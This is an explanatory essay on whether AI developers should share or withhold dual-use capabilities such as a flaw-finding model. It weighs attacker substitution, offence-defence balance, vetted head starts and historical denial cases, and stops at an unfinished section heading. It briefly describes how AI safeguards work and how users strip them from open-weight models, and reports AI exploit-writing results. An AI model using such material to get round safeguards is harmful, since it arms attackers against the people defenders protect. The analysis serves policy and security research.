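# Equipping Defenders and Planners Against Catastrophic Risks When the Same Capabilities Can Be Misused

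## The choice between equipping defenders and denying attackers

A dual-use capability is knowledge, a tool or a service that can be used for both protection and attack. For example, research on how a virus spreads helps a health ministry plan for an epidemic, but parts of it might help someone start one. Other examples are detailed satellite images and software that searches for weaknesses in other software. The company, government or laboratory that controls such a capability has to decide who else may have it. Sharing it strengthens the people who guard against catastrophes and perhaps also the people who would cause them. Withholding it from everyone, or from all but a small group, weakens both, though not necessarily by the same amount.

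In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic tested whether the model could turn flaws in the Firefox web browser into exploits, meaning working attacks. An earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, had found the flaws, and Mozilla had since repaired them. Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview to write exploits. The skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, which also made the model better at repairing flaws.

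Mozilla also had an early version of the model. Later that month, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced that the newest Firefox fixed 271 flaws found by Mythos Preview, compared with 22 from the earlier work with Opus 4.6. Mozilla was hopeful that this kind of work would shrink attackers' advantage. A browser is too large for its makers to check everywhere with older methods, and an attacker who can pay for months of expert work needs only one flaw that they missed. Mozilla argued that if finding flaws becomes cheap, the makers can eventually find them all.

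Whether a model that finds software flaws helps defenders or attackers depends on who uses it first. If a criminal group had run the same model on Mozilla's browser before Mozilla did, it would have had a list of possible ways in. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* warns that such models can reportedly cut the time needed to find a flaw and build an exploit from months to hours. Both attackers and the developers who repair flaws can benefit from that speed. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies and open-source developers, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

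### Defenders, planners and the tools they share with attackers

A defender is anyone who prevents or detects attacks or repairs the damage they cause, such as a software maintainer, a hospital's security team or a public health laboratory. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes defenders in nine government organisations who used advanced AI models for a month to scan their organisations' own published code. They recorded 407 findings, fixed every critical weakness among them, and spent £13,000 on the models.

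Planners prepare responses in advance. For example, an emergency manager decides where evacuees will sleep, and a relief agency works out which roads lorries will still be able to use after a flood. Planners usually cannot stop an attack, but they need to know whom it would hit and what would run short. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, cites evidence that AI could make disaster forecasting, monitoring and response faster and more accurate.

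Uplift is how much more a person achieves with a tool than with the next best thing available. If a student completes six of ten laboratory tasks with an AI model, and would have completed five with a textbook and a search engine, the uplift is one task. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents conflicting uses of the word. The research organisation RAND counts any improvement in human performance that comes from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute ties the term to harmful tasks and bad actors. OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model over its predecessor, with no human in the comparison. RAND's broad sense is the useful one for decisions about access, because those decisions require weighing defenders' uplift against attackers'.

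Developers try to separate defenders from attackers with safeguards, which are refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans that limit what an AI model will do for a user. For example, a chatbot might refuse to write ransomware, and its developer might then close the user's account. Safeguards work least well when defenders and attackers make the same request. *Navigating Dual-Use*, a 2024 guide from the AI security company Irregular, gives the example of a question about exploiting a common kind of memory error, which a security researcher or a state hacking group might ask. Any rule for answering will therefore turn away some defenders and help some attackers, and a stricter rule helps fewer attackers only by turning away more defenders. Irregular suggests that developers use more information, such as the user's history, how advanced the request is, or whether a newly published flaw is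 still unrepaired on most machines.

None of this applies for long to an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. One example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Its users can adapt it to a neglected language or run it on confidential records without sending them to anyone. They can also remove its safeguards and run it offline, where no one can monitor them, and the developer cannot recall it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the best open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones. A company that withholds a closed model may therefore delay misuse by only months.

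Vetted access means giving a capability only to users whose identity and purpose someone has checked. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which calls the broader strategy "differential access", describes a hypothetical developer whose model can find complex flaws in code. The developer first chooses a goal, which is to reduce flaws in widely used open-source software. It then gives an AI agent built on the model to vetted researchers and maintainers before anyone else, rather than withholding the model or publishing it.

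### Why catastrophe changes the choice

A risk is catastrophic when the harm could be so large or widespread that a society could not absorb it and carry on roughly as before. Such harm is also irreversible. An office that loses its files to criminals can often restore them from a backup, but nothing can bring back the people a pandemic kills across dozens of countries.

Most technologies become safer through trial and error, as manufacturers fix the problems found in earlier versions. The Course Correct, an essay series on offence and defence, points out that society cannot learn this way from technologies where a single failure may be unacceptable. Defences such as vaccines, software fixes and evacuation plans therefore have to exist beforehand.

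When a single successful attack would be intolerable, both possible mistakes are more serious. Arming even a few attackers is very dangerous, but leaving planners without good tools also does more harm than it would for an ordinary hazard, because there is no second chance to prepare. Caution may not always mean withholding. A developer can release next year a model it holds back today, but can never take back a published one, which favours waiting. However, a health ministry that loses a year of preparation before an outbreak cannot recover that year either.

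### Three questions

Attackers who are denied a tool may turn to a cruder one, meaning one that is less capable, less precise or less reliable. This is a form of substitution, which criminologists call displacement, in which an attacker moves to another tool, target or method when the preferred one is out of reach. Attackers may also give up, wait, steal the tool, or find an equal from another supplier. Models of attackers' choice differ on which response to expect.

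Denying attackers a tool can increase total harm if they switch to a cruder one, because a weapon that its user cannot aim may hurt more bystanders. In a hypothetical case, ten attackers with a good tool each have a one-in-five chance of success, so two succeed on average. Without that tool, all ten switch to a cruder one that works one time in twenty, and the average falls to 0.5 successes. If each success with the cruder tool does twice the damage, total harm drops by half. If each does five times the damage, total harm rises by a quarter. So neither a record of failed attacks nor proof that attackers switched is enough on its own to show whether denial reduced harm.

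The offence-defence balance is the ratio of what an attack costs the attacker to what protection costs the defender. The Course Correct draws on the study of war to argue that a technology's balance depends on who is attacking whom and for what, though people often speak as if it had just one. The essay imagines a country that builds a wall to keep out an invading neighbour. A second neighbour has a biological weapon but has not used it for fear that the disease would spread back across the border, and the wall removes that fear. A measure can therefore work against the attacker its designers had in mind and still increase the total danger.

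Defenders and planners can also lose out when a capability is restricted. *Asymmetry by Design* describes an "offensive overhang", in which organisations grow steadily more exposed because adversaries have a capability that their own defenders lack. Bengio and colleagues warn that overly broad restrictions can slow the spread of defensive technology and weaken national security. These losses are easy to overlook because a flaw that nobody found or an evacuation plan that nobody improved leaves little trace. They also depend on separability, the degree to which planners can have the part of a capability they need without the part that attackers need.

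How much loss to defenders is worth accepting depends on how much withholding a capability would hinder attackers. If every attacker found an equal substitute the next day, withholding it would make no one safer and any loss to defenders would be needless, but if most attackers gave up, even a heavy loss to defenders might be worth accepting.

### Three positions

Many people in parts of the AI safety community want to withhold dangerous capabilities widely. The policy analyst Helen Toner lays out their argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* before rejecting it. Proponents argue that advanced AI could make it much easier to attack critical infrastructure or release a new biological weapon, and that enough people would try. They therefore want to stop such AI from spreading, somewhat as governments do with nuclear weapons. Even an imperfect barrier would remove a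 good part of the danger, on this view, if it stopped the many attackers with little skill or patience.

Others would release capabilities widely and rely on defence. Many open-source developers hold this view, as do researchers and smaller organisations that could never afford to build such systems themselves, because they expect many users to find more flaws and more good uses than a chosen few would. Critics of state control reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* accepts that people may misuse AI but stresses that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons took an inspection agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Even then, non-proliferation was only somewhat enforceable, and only because bombs need enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck with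 no obvious equivalent for a file that anyone can copy. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, share some of these concerns without calling for release. They argue that controlling the spread of AI gets harder as developers multiply, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones.

The middle position is to give vetted users access first. AI developers and cybersecurity specialists often favour it because they expect attackers to catch up eventually and want defenders to use the time until then. Toner calls this head start an adaptation buffer. Carlini and colleagues defend their company's limited release on these grounds, and cite the history of fuzzers, programs that bombard other software with random input until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but defenders now rely on them. The researchers expect AI to follow the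 same course after a dangerous transition.

Vetting also has drawbacks, because someone must run the checks and whoever draws up the list will leave people out. *Asymmetry by Design* would open its middle tier to security firms, software suppliers and operators of critical infrastructure, while small businesses might get no direct access. It also recommends open promotion for low-risk capabilities and near-total denial for the most dangerous, so a person can consistently hold all three positions about different tools. Much of the disagreement is about how soon attackers will have equivalent tools anyway and how many of the defenders who matter would be on the list.

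### What the evidence can show

Theory can identify the conditions under which denial would reduce or increase harm, but not how often those conditions hold. Evidence on that comes from historical cases in which a government or company took a tool away from attackers. These cases involved real attackers with real stakes, which no experiment can match, but other things changed at the same time, and attackers who quietly gave up were rarely recorded.

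Controlled tests are better at isolating causes because researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without an AI model, then compare the results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, lists weaknesses of these tests. Samples are often small, and participants in the comparison group may use AI at home or encounter it in an ordinary search engine, which shrinks the measured difference.

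Researchers also disagree about what the tests are for. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls for a stricter statistical threshold than usual (0.005) for any new causal claim. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a trial with volunteers, after which the researchers decided that formal hypothesis testing made little sense for such studies and that a rich description of how people's behaviour changes would be more useful. A decision about access seems to require knowing both the size of an effect and how it comes about. But neither design measures whether people who fail with one weapon would switch to another, because the researchers choose the task.

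The misuse records that AI companies and security firms publish show what attackers chose, but only for attackers who were caught. Bengio and colleagues add that a rise in reported attacks may come from AI, better detection or something unrelated. Attackers who switch from a monitored service to an open-weight model run at home also drop out of the records, and a study of substitution needs to measure that kind of switch.

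The most direct evidence on this choice comes from recent episodes in which defenders gained or lost a capability. It is easy to count the flaws that were found and repaired in those episodes, but hard to count the attacks that never happened. Counts of flaws found can also mislead, because the British government teams learned that AI agents produce candidate findings far faster than people can check them, and each one still has to go through the ordinary repair process before anybody is safer.

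## What theory predicts when a tool is withheld

Arguments about withholding a tool usually start from a model of how attackers choose. The simplest model comes from economics. An attacker compares the tools within reach and picks the one with the highest expected gain:

expected gain = (chance of success × payoff) − cost

The payoff is whatever the attacker wants, such as money or a political concession. The drawbacks include the price of the tool, the time it takes to learn and the risk of prison. The attacker can also do nothing, which gains zero.

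The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler are known for applying this reasoning to terrorism. The University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources* explains their underlying idea that terrorist groups economise on scarce resources much as firms do. When one kind of attack becomes more expensive, the groups switch to similar kinds.

### Giving up, switching or getting the tool anyway

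Suppose an advanced tool gives an attacker a 5% chance of a success worth 1,000 units and takes 10 units to use. The expected gain is 50 − 10 = 40 units. A cruder tool gives a 30% chance of a success worth 10 units and takes 1 unit to use. Its expected gain is 3 − 1 = 2 units, so the attacker chooses the advanced tool.

An attacker can usually still get a withheld tool, but at a higher cost, because they have to steal it, pay a middleman, build a copy or wait for a rival product. If the extra cost is below 38 units, the advanced tool is still the better choice, so the attacker gets it. Above 38, the attacker switches to the cruder tool. If the cruder tool cost 4 units instead of 1, using it would be worse than doing nothing, and an attacker facing an extra cost above 40 would give up. A company that withholds an AI model can influence how hard the model is to get, but it usually can't control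 what else is available.

Enders and Sandler (1995), in *Terrorism*, point out that models of choice also allow for complements, which are things people use together. Denying someone one complement reduces their use of both. For example, a fraudster might use an AI model to write convincing emails and old malware to exploit whoever opens them. Without the model, fewer people open the emails, so the malware becomes less useful.

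If the attacker's payoff equals the damage to society, each attempt does 50 units of expected damage with the advanced tool and 3 with the cruder one, so switching to the cruder tool cuts the harm by 94%. This is the basic argument for denial, and it works as long as the cruder tool does the same job, only less well.

However, a cruder tool may be cheap enough to use repeatedly, and 17 attempts at 3 units each do more damage than one attempt with the advanced tool. It may also be harder to aim, so it can harm bystanders the attacker doesn't care about, making the damage much larger than the attacker's payoff. In this example, the cruder tool would have to do about 167 units of damage per success, rather than 10, for one attempt to be as harmful as one with the advanced tool.

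Monitoring can also reverse the result. Suppose the advanced tool is an online service whose owner catches 95% of attackers before they do harm. Each attacker on the service then does 2.5 units of expected damage, so driving them to an unmonitored tool, with which each would do 3, slightly increases the expected damage.

Government measures may also have made terrorist attacks more dangerous. According to NSF, the US government's science funding agency, Sandler and Enders found that terrorist incidents became rarer while the likelihood of death or injury rose. They attributed this partly to the growing role of religious groups and amateurs, and partly to how governments responded to threats.

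### A worked example

Suppose 100 attackers like this one all use the advanced tool. Each has a 5% chance of doing 1,000 units of damage, so the expected total is 100 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 5,000 units. The tool's owner then withholds it. The table shows what happens if withholding mostly works and if the tool leaks.

| | No denial | Denial works | Denial leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers who keep the advanced tool | 100 | 5 | 60 |
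| Attackers who move to the cruder tool | 0 | 80 | 30 |
| Attackers who give up | 0 | 15 | 10 |
| Expected damage | 5,000 | 490 | 3,090 |
| Break-even multiplier | – | 10.2 | 1.6 |

When denial works, the five attackers who keep the tool do 250 units of expected damage and the 80 who switch do 240, for a total of 490. When denial largely fails, the 60 who keep the tool do 3,000 units and the 30 who switch do 90, for a total of 3,090.

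The last row accounts for defenders and planners, who also lose the tool. If they are less prepared, each successful attack does more damage. The break-even multiplier is how many times worse that damage would have to be before denial did more harm than good. When denial works, the multiplier is 5,000 ÷ 490, or about 10. For damage to rise that much, the withheld tool would have to prevent 90% of the damage from an attack, which few tools do. When denial leaks, the multiplier is 5,000 ÷ 3,090, or about 1.6, and withholding a tool that prevents 40% of the damage would be a mistake.

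In both cases, total damage depends much more on how many attackers keep the advanced tool than on how many switch, because each attacker who keeps it adds 50 units and each one who switches adds 3. If defenders also lost the tool and this doubled the damage from every attack, and if every attacker who lost it switched rather than giving up, denial would reduce total damage only if it took the tool away from at least 54 of the 100 attackers.

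### What the example leaves out

The example treats all attackers as equally skilled. In practice, the five who keep a restricted tool are probably the most capable of the hundred. Suppose each of them has a 20% chance of success and the other 95 have a little over 4%, so that expected damage without denial is still 5,000 units. Denial then leaves 1,240 units instead of 490, and the break-even multiplier drops from about 10 to about 4.

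If 1,000 units is a disaster from which a society cannot recover, people may care less about expected damage than about the chance of even one such disaster. With 100 attackers acting independently, that chance is over 99%. It falls to about 23% if five keep the tool, but only to about 95% if 60 do. Leaky denial that leaves 60 attackers with the tool therefore prevents nearly 40% of the expected damage but hardly changes the chance of a catastrophe.

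Planners also use their tools to prepare for disasters that aren't attacks. A model that forecasts how a disease will spread is useful whether the outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate. Suppose natural disasters also do 5,000 units of damage, and losing the tool makes them worse by the same factor. The break-even multiplier then falls to about 1.8 when denial works and 1.2 when it leaks. This seriously weakens the case for withholding planning tools, because natural disasters are common and deliberate catastrophes are rare.

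Attackers' motives may also be more complicated than the rational-choice model assumes. In *The Strategic Calculus of Terrorism*, a study of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, Clauset, Heger and colleagues (2010) argue that earlier research focused too much on how groups react to government countermeasures, and that competition between groups, public opinion and political events also affect whether a group turns to terrorism. If a group attacks mainly to outdo a rival, it may choose whatever gets the most attention, and making one tool harder to get may matter little. A defender of the model could count attention as a benefit of the attack, but the model would then predict little until someone measured how much attention each kind of attack brings.

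The example also has no clock. Most denials only delay attackers, and they delay some attackers much longer than others.

### Whom withholding delays

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) builds a model around this point with three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal a withheld AI model or find a foreign equivalent. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. Many defenders are small organisations with no other way to get the capability. Withholding affects each group only until it finds an adequate substitute, which happens after a random delay.

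If a group finds substitutes at an average rate of λ per year, the chance that one of its members still lacks a substitute after t years is e^(−λt). For example, suppose sophisticated attackers take six months on average to find a substitute and defenders take two years. After one year, about 14% of the attackers and 61% of the defenders would still lack one. Withholding the tool would therefore hold back a much larger share of defenders than of sophisticated attackers.

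Commey also shows how this conclusion can fail. If the tool were five times as useful to an attacker as to a defender, release would still help attackers slightly more than defenders in that example. If defenders were the quicker group, release would mostly help attackers. Opportunistic attackers may also have no other route, in which case release gives them almost the full benefit of the tool. The table's column where denial works therefore fairly describes opportunists, while the column where it leaks is closer to what one would expect from states and organised crime.

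Commey ran the model with 2,048 combinations of assumptions to compare four policies: keeping the AI model under the developer's control, giving it to selected defenders before releasing it, releasing it at once with safeguards, and releasing it with few restrictions. Each was best in some cases. Developer control did well when opportunistic misuse was severe and sophisticated attackers were slow to find substitutes. It was best in 38% of cases in the highest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse, but in under 3% in the lowest quarter. Release with safeguards did better as more defenders made good use of the tool. Users can remove the safeguards, but in the model the safeguards still deter some opportunists, who may not bother to remove them.

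Commey stresses that these percentages are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges chosen. Control was best in about 8% of cases with narrower ranges and 32% with wider ones. The model is more useful as a guide to what a decision-maker should find out, especially how long each group would take to find a substitute.

### When both sides get better tools

Even when attackers and defenders both have a tool, its effect can depend on how powerful it is. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, concluded that when both sides increase their efforts by the same amount, attackers often benefit at first and defenders benefit later.

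Their model of software flaws shows why. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find some at random. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only the ones the defender missed. If each side finds two, each of the attacker's flaws has an 80% chance of having been missed by the defender, so the attacker has 1.6 usable flaws on average. If each side finds five, the attacker has 2.5. But if each finds eight, the attacker is back down to 1.6, and if each finds all ten, the attacker has none.

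Better tools for everyone therefore make things worse until defenders start to find most of the flaws, so a modest improvement may be more dangerous than a large one. Mozilla hopes that Firefox's makers will eventually find every flaw, which would put them well past this turning point.

The same model shows why it matters so much who gets a tool. If defenders find eight flaws and attackers find two, attackers have an average of 0.4 usable flaws, compared with 6.4 if those numbers are reversed.

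Garfinkel and Dafoe list conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern:

- A fully defended point is safe, as when a repaired flaw is useless to an attacker.
- With enough effort, defenders can cover every point.
- Before they reach that level, attackers can find gaps.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and can succeed if it succeeds at even one.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Interceptors sometimes miss, so if both sides fire twice as many missiles, twice as many get through. A ship could prevent this only by filling the air with so many interceptors that nothing could pass, but they would start getting in each other's way long before then. More missiles on both sides therefore keep helping the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for future work, so their result gives no direct reason to expect that better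 biological tools for everyone would eventually favour defence.

Even for software, defenders probably can never cover every point, because programmers keep writing code with new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe's simple model assumes a fixed number of flaws. When programmers keep adding flaws, they expect defenders to win in the long run only if defenders find them faster than programmers add them. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) studied the related question of whether repeated testing and repair can make an AI system safe. They proved that defenders will eventually block every attack on a fixed list if each unblocked attack always has some chance of being discovered, the repairs work, and later updates do not undo them. If the list keeps growing, defenders may eventually block any particular attack but never have them all blocked at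 once.

The security researcher Eric Rescorla raised another doubt, arguing that attackers rarely find the same flaws as defenders, so each repair takes little away from attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that this may be true when both sides find only a small share of the flaws, but it cannot remain true once defenders find most of them. AI may also increase the overlap, because attackers and defenders may tend to find the same flaws if they use similar models. That would help defenders, who would repair the flaws that both sides find.

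### Publishing knowledge that could help an attacker

A scientist deciding whether to publish a dangerous result has much the same problem as a company deciding whether to release a tool. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out how to tell whether publication would help attackers more than defenders.

In theory, how much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or learning it from each other, and whether they could understand and use it. Publication most helps people who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but could not have made it themselves. A state weapons laboratory may already have the knowledge, and an angry teenager may not be able to use it.

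Defenders have to pass the same tests, and they also need a defence worth building and a way to get it to the people who need it. Software usually meets both of these extra conditions, because a programmer can often write a fix within weeks and send it to millions of computers over the internet. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. For some viruses, a vaccine may be impossible however much scientists learn about them.

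Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI would often resemble the locks. Their example was criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and nobody can send out a software update to change that. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws would.

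Critics of caution often argue that someone else will publish soon anyway. When OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 in 2019, two master's students at Brown University released their own version to show how easily an attacker could do the same. Shevlane and Dafoe answer that researchers should ask what rule they would want their whole field to follow, rather than what difference one paper makes. This is a good answer for a field that can agree on rules, but it is much less persuasive for a company whose rivals will not hold back.

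Shevlane and Dafoe's conclusion about AI also needs some updating. In 2020 they were thinking mostly about fake text and voices. Models such as Mythos Preview find flaws in software, the kind of weakness the pair considered easiest to repair. Their argument is therefore more favourable to some uses of today's AI than to the uses they had in mind, and less favourable to biology, where a defence may take years to develop or never arrive.

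The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is an obvious example. But information can do harm even when it contains no instructions, because a general idea can be enough for someone skilled, and knowing that a thing is possible can encourage others to try it.

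Planners should worry most about what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. There are countless ways to do harm, and an attacker has to search for the effective ones. A public report on a country's worst vulnerabilities saves an attacker much of that search, even if every fact in it was already public. It helps the attacker more when the planners have done their work well.

The risks of publishing do not by themselves mean that planners should keep quiet. Bostrom notes that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because people infer from the secrecy that there is something worth finding. In the 1980s, the British government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former intelligence officer, and it became a bestseller. Bostrom also says that his paper does not weigh the harms of information against its benefits. A ministry can learn from it that publishing a list of weak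 hospitals carries a risk, but still has to compare that risk with the chance that publication will shame someone into fixing them.

### Head start

A head start is useful only if defenders can act before attackers catch up.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this as a race over software flaws. A defender has to find a flaw, write, test and release a fix, then wait for users to install it, while an attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit. The paper estimates how likely each side, using different AI models, is to complete each step in a given week. The table shows the average times that follow from these estimates for a single flaw if both sides start together. The newer model is Mythos Preview and the older one is Opus 4.6.

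| Who has the newer model | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender sends out a fix after |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Everyone | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Only the defender | 12 weeks | 10 weeks |

Giving everyone the newer model speeds up the attacker more than the defender. Withholding it from everyone leaves the attacker slightly ahead. The defender wins the race only if the defender alone has the newer model, and even then users need about nine more weeks to install the fix.

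In the full model, giving Mythos Preview to defenders first cut their expected losses by more than a quarter compared with releasing it to everyone at once. In a case with two flaws, the best head start was about 168 days, counting what the delay cost the developer.

The exact figures deserve little trust because Landolt and colleagues got the weekly chances of success by asking GPT-5.1 to play five security experts and estimate them from test results. The explanation behind the figures is more convincing, since a defender has more steps to complete than an attacker, but *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) provides some evidence against it. The paper describes contests in which AI agents attacked and defended computers at the same time. When defenders also had to keep their services running, there was no statistically significant difference between how often attackers got in and how often defenders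 succeeded. However, contestants only have to protect their own machines, while a company like Mozilla has to wait for millions of people to update theirs.

A bigger weakness is that Landolt and colleagues assume attackers are stuck with the older model until the head start ends, when they may in fact find an equivalent elsewhere. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) grants that restrictions gain time but points to how quickly a second developer caught up with Mythos Preview. On 30 April 2026, the same month that Anthropic announced its model, the UK AI Security Institute published tests in which another company's model scored 71.4% on expert-level hacking tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. Attackers could not necessarily use that second model, but its quick arrival makes a head start of 168 days look less secure. Open-weight models, which attackers certainly can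 use, also catch up after some months.

Commey's model does allow for attackers finding substitutes, and it gives a simple formula for the chance that defenders finish first. If defenders put a protection in place at an average rate of μ per year, attackers find a substitute at a rate of λ per year, and the head start lasts τ years, then

chance that the head start works = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

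If defenders take two years on average and attackers take three months, a one-year head start has only an 11% chance of working. A longer one would hardly help, because the chance would still be only about 11% even if the developer never released the tool. If defenders instead take about five months and attackers about a year, the speeds Commey uses as a starting point, the same head start has about a 70% chance of working.

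A developer that wants a head start to succeed should therefore focus less on its length and more on how quickly defenders can use it. A hospital with early access to a flaw-finding model gains almost nothing if it has nobody to install the fixes. Defenders outside the programme gain only if someone inside it repairs the software they use.

Bostrom also argues that if a country can never keep more than about one generation of weapons secret, inventing new generations faster will not increase its lead and will only bring both sides to more destructive weapons sooner. The same could be true of an AI company that gives defenders each new model a few months early. If attackers are always about one model behind, faster progress gives defenders no extra time and leaves attackers with more dangerous models.

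### Separability

A head start gives defenders a capability before attackers get it. Giving planners only the parts of it they need works well when attackers need very different parts.

Shevlane and Dafoe use nuclear weapons as an example. Someone designing a shelter needs to know how large the explosion might be and where the fallout might go, but a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge would not help them. A government can therefore tell its emergency planners nearly everything they need to know about a nuclear attack without revealing how to make a bomb.

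A relief agency preparing for an epidemic needs to know how many people might fall ill each week and how many hospital beds they would need, but not how to make the disease spread faster. A developer could offer a service that answers the first kind of question but not the second. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, note that restricting how people can interact with a model can limit misuse. But it can also rule out sophisticated uses that nobody anticipated, and an unfamiliar epidemic is likely to raise questions the developer did not think of.

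Separation is much harder when defenders and attackers need the same thing. Both must know where a flaw in a program is, the defender to repair it and the attacker to exploit it. The repair also often reveals the flaw to attackers who compare the old and new versions of the program, and they can then attack everyone who has not yet installed the update. Landolt and colleagues include such attackers in their model.

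Some tools that look purely defensive have the same problem. The researchers who built Grover, a model that writes fake news, also built a detector for its articles. When they used the detector to filter out the articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect. Anyone with the detector could do the same, and Shevlane and Dafoe give this as a reason not to make such detectors freely available.

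Scientists can also release only part of their work, such as the main finding without the code, or the code without the trained model. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that each part helps different people. Experts may be able to recreate the code from a paper, so withholding it mainly stops people with less skill. These include unskilled attackers, but also small hospitals and local emergency offices that need something ready to use.

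The result of the worked example depends heavily on whether what planners need can be separated from what attackers need. If planners can keep everything they need, losing the rest of the tool does not make attacks or natural disasters worse, so the damage multiplier stays at 1. Denial then does some good even if 60 of the 100 attackers get the tool anyway. If planners and attackers need exactly the same thing, denial can easily do more harm than good when some attackers still get the tool.

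## What attackers did when they lost a tool, from aircraft hijacking to Starlink

Governments and companies have often taken tools away from attackers, but researchers have rarely counted what the attackers did next. Some of the earliest careful counts concern airport metal detectors. In January 1973 the US government began requiring airlines to screen every passenger. *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking* (Landes, 1978) counted 11 hijackings in the United States over the next four years. It estimated that there would have been 41 to 67 more if screening had not begun and the risk of arrest had stayed at its 1972 level.

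Landes counted only hijackings, so he could not tell whether would-be hijackers had turned to something else. Enders and Sandler looked for that switch in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), using quarterly counts of each type of international terrorist attack from 1968 to 1988. They fitted a vector autoregression, a set of equations in which the number of attacks of each type depends on the recent numbers of every type. They included a variable set to 0 before the metal detectors arrived and 1 afterwards to measure how much the number of attacks of each type shifted.

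Hijackings fell, while other kinds of hostage-taking and assassinations rose. Similarly, when governments fortified their embassies, fewer attackers seized buildings and more carried out assassinations. An embassy siege can end without any deaths, so that switch may well have killed more people.

The method has no comparison group, because there was no similar world without metal detectors. In February 1973, weeks after screening began, Cuba agreed to prosecute or return people who hijacked American aircraft, which closed off a favourite destination. The data also count incidents rather than deaths. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) examined 1,101 attempts worldwide and found that the policies significantly reduced only hijackings by people who were not terrorists, such as those who wanted a ransom or a free flight. If terrorists hardly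 changed their hijacking, the rise in kidnappings and assassinations needs another explanation.

### What burglars and car thieves do

Criminologists have studied far more cases. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a crime harder to commit, such as better locks and street lighting. Some evaluations checked for several forms of displacement, such as to another street, time of day or method, so the review covered 574 observations. Displacement appeared in 26% of them. In another 27%, crime also fell in places or forms that the measure did not cover, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. This may have been because offenders were unsure where the new risk ended.

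Thirteen of the evaluations had enough data to compare the crime prevented with the crime that moved elsewhere. When crime moved, the increase elsewhere was usually smaller than the reduction, so the measure still reduced crime overall.

This is good evidence against the common belief that determined offenders always find another way. But the percentages count observations, not crimes, and evaluators looked most often for crime moving to nearby streets, so they would usually have missed a burglar who took up fraud. Most of the offenders were also opportunists.

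Steering locks show that a measure's effect depends heavily on whether it leaves easy alternatives. From 1971, Britain required them only on new cars, and thieves turned to older cars. West Germany had required them on all cars in the 1960s, and car theft fell overall.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Few groups have tried to kill large numbers of people with unconventional weapons, so the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo comes up repeatedly as an example. In the early 1990s it tried to make biological weapons and released what it had produced, with no known deaths. It also worked on chemical weapons, and used the nerve agent sarin to attack the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and the Tokyo underground in 1995. The two attacks killed about twenty people and injured thousands.

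The group had money, trained scientists and little interference from the police for years, but its biological programme still failed. The case shows that a group with a fixed aim may work on several weapons at once and use whichever it can get to work. It does not show how attackers respond when they are denied a weapon, because nobody had denied this group its preferred one.

The case of Aum Shinrikyo also complicates the idea of a cruder tool. A biological weapon can in principle kill far more people than a chemical one, but Aum's biological weapons did not work and its chemical ones did. If a government had blocked the biological programme earlier, the group might have moved its people to chemical weapons sooner. Denying a tool reduces harm only if the attacker could have made it work, or would have learned to in time. One group's failure in the 1990s is weak evidence of how often other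 attackers would fail, especially if AI models can supply some of the skill that Aum lacked.

### Unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike

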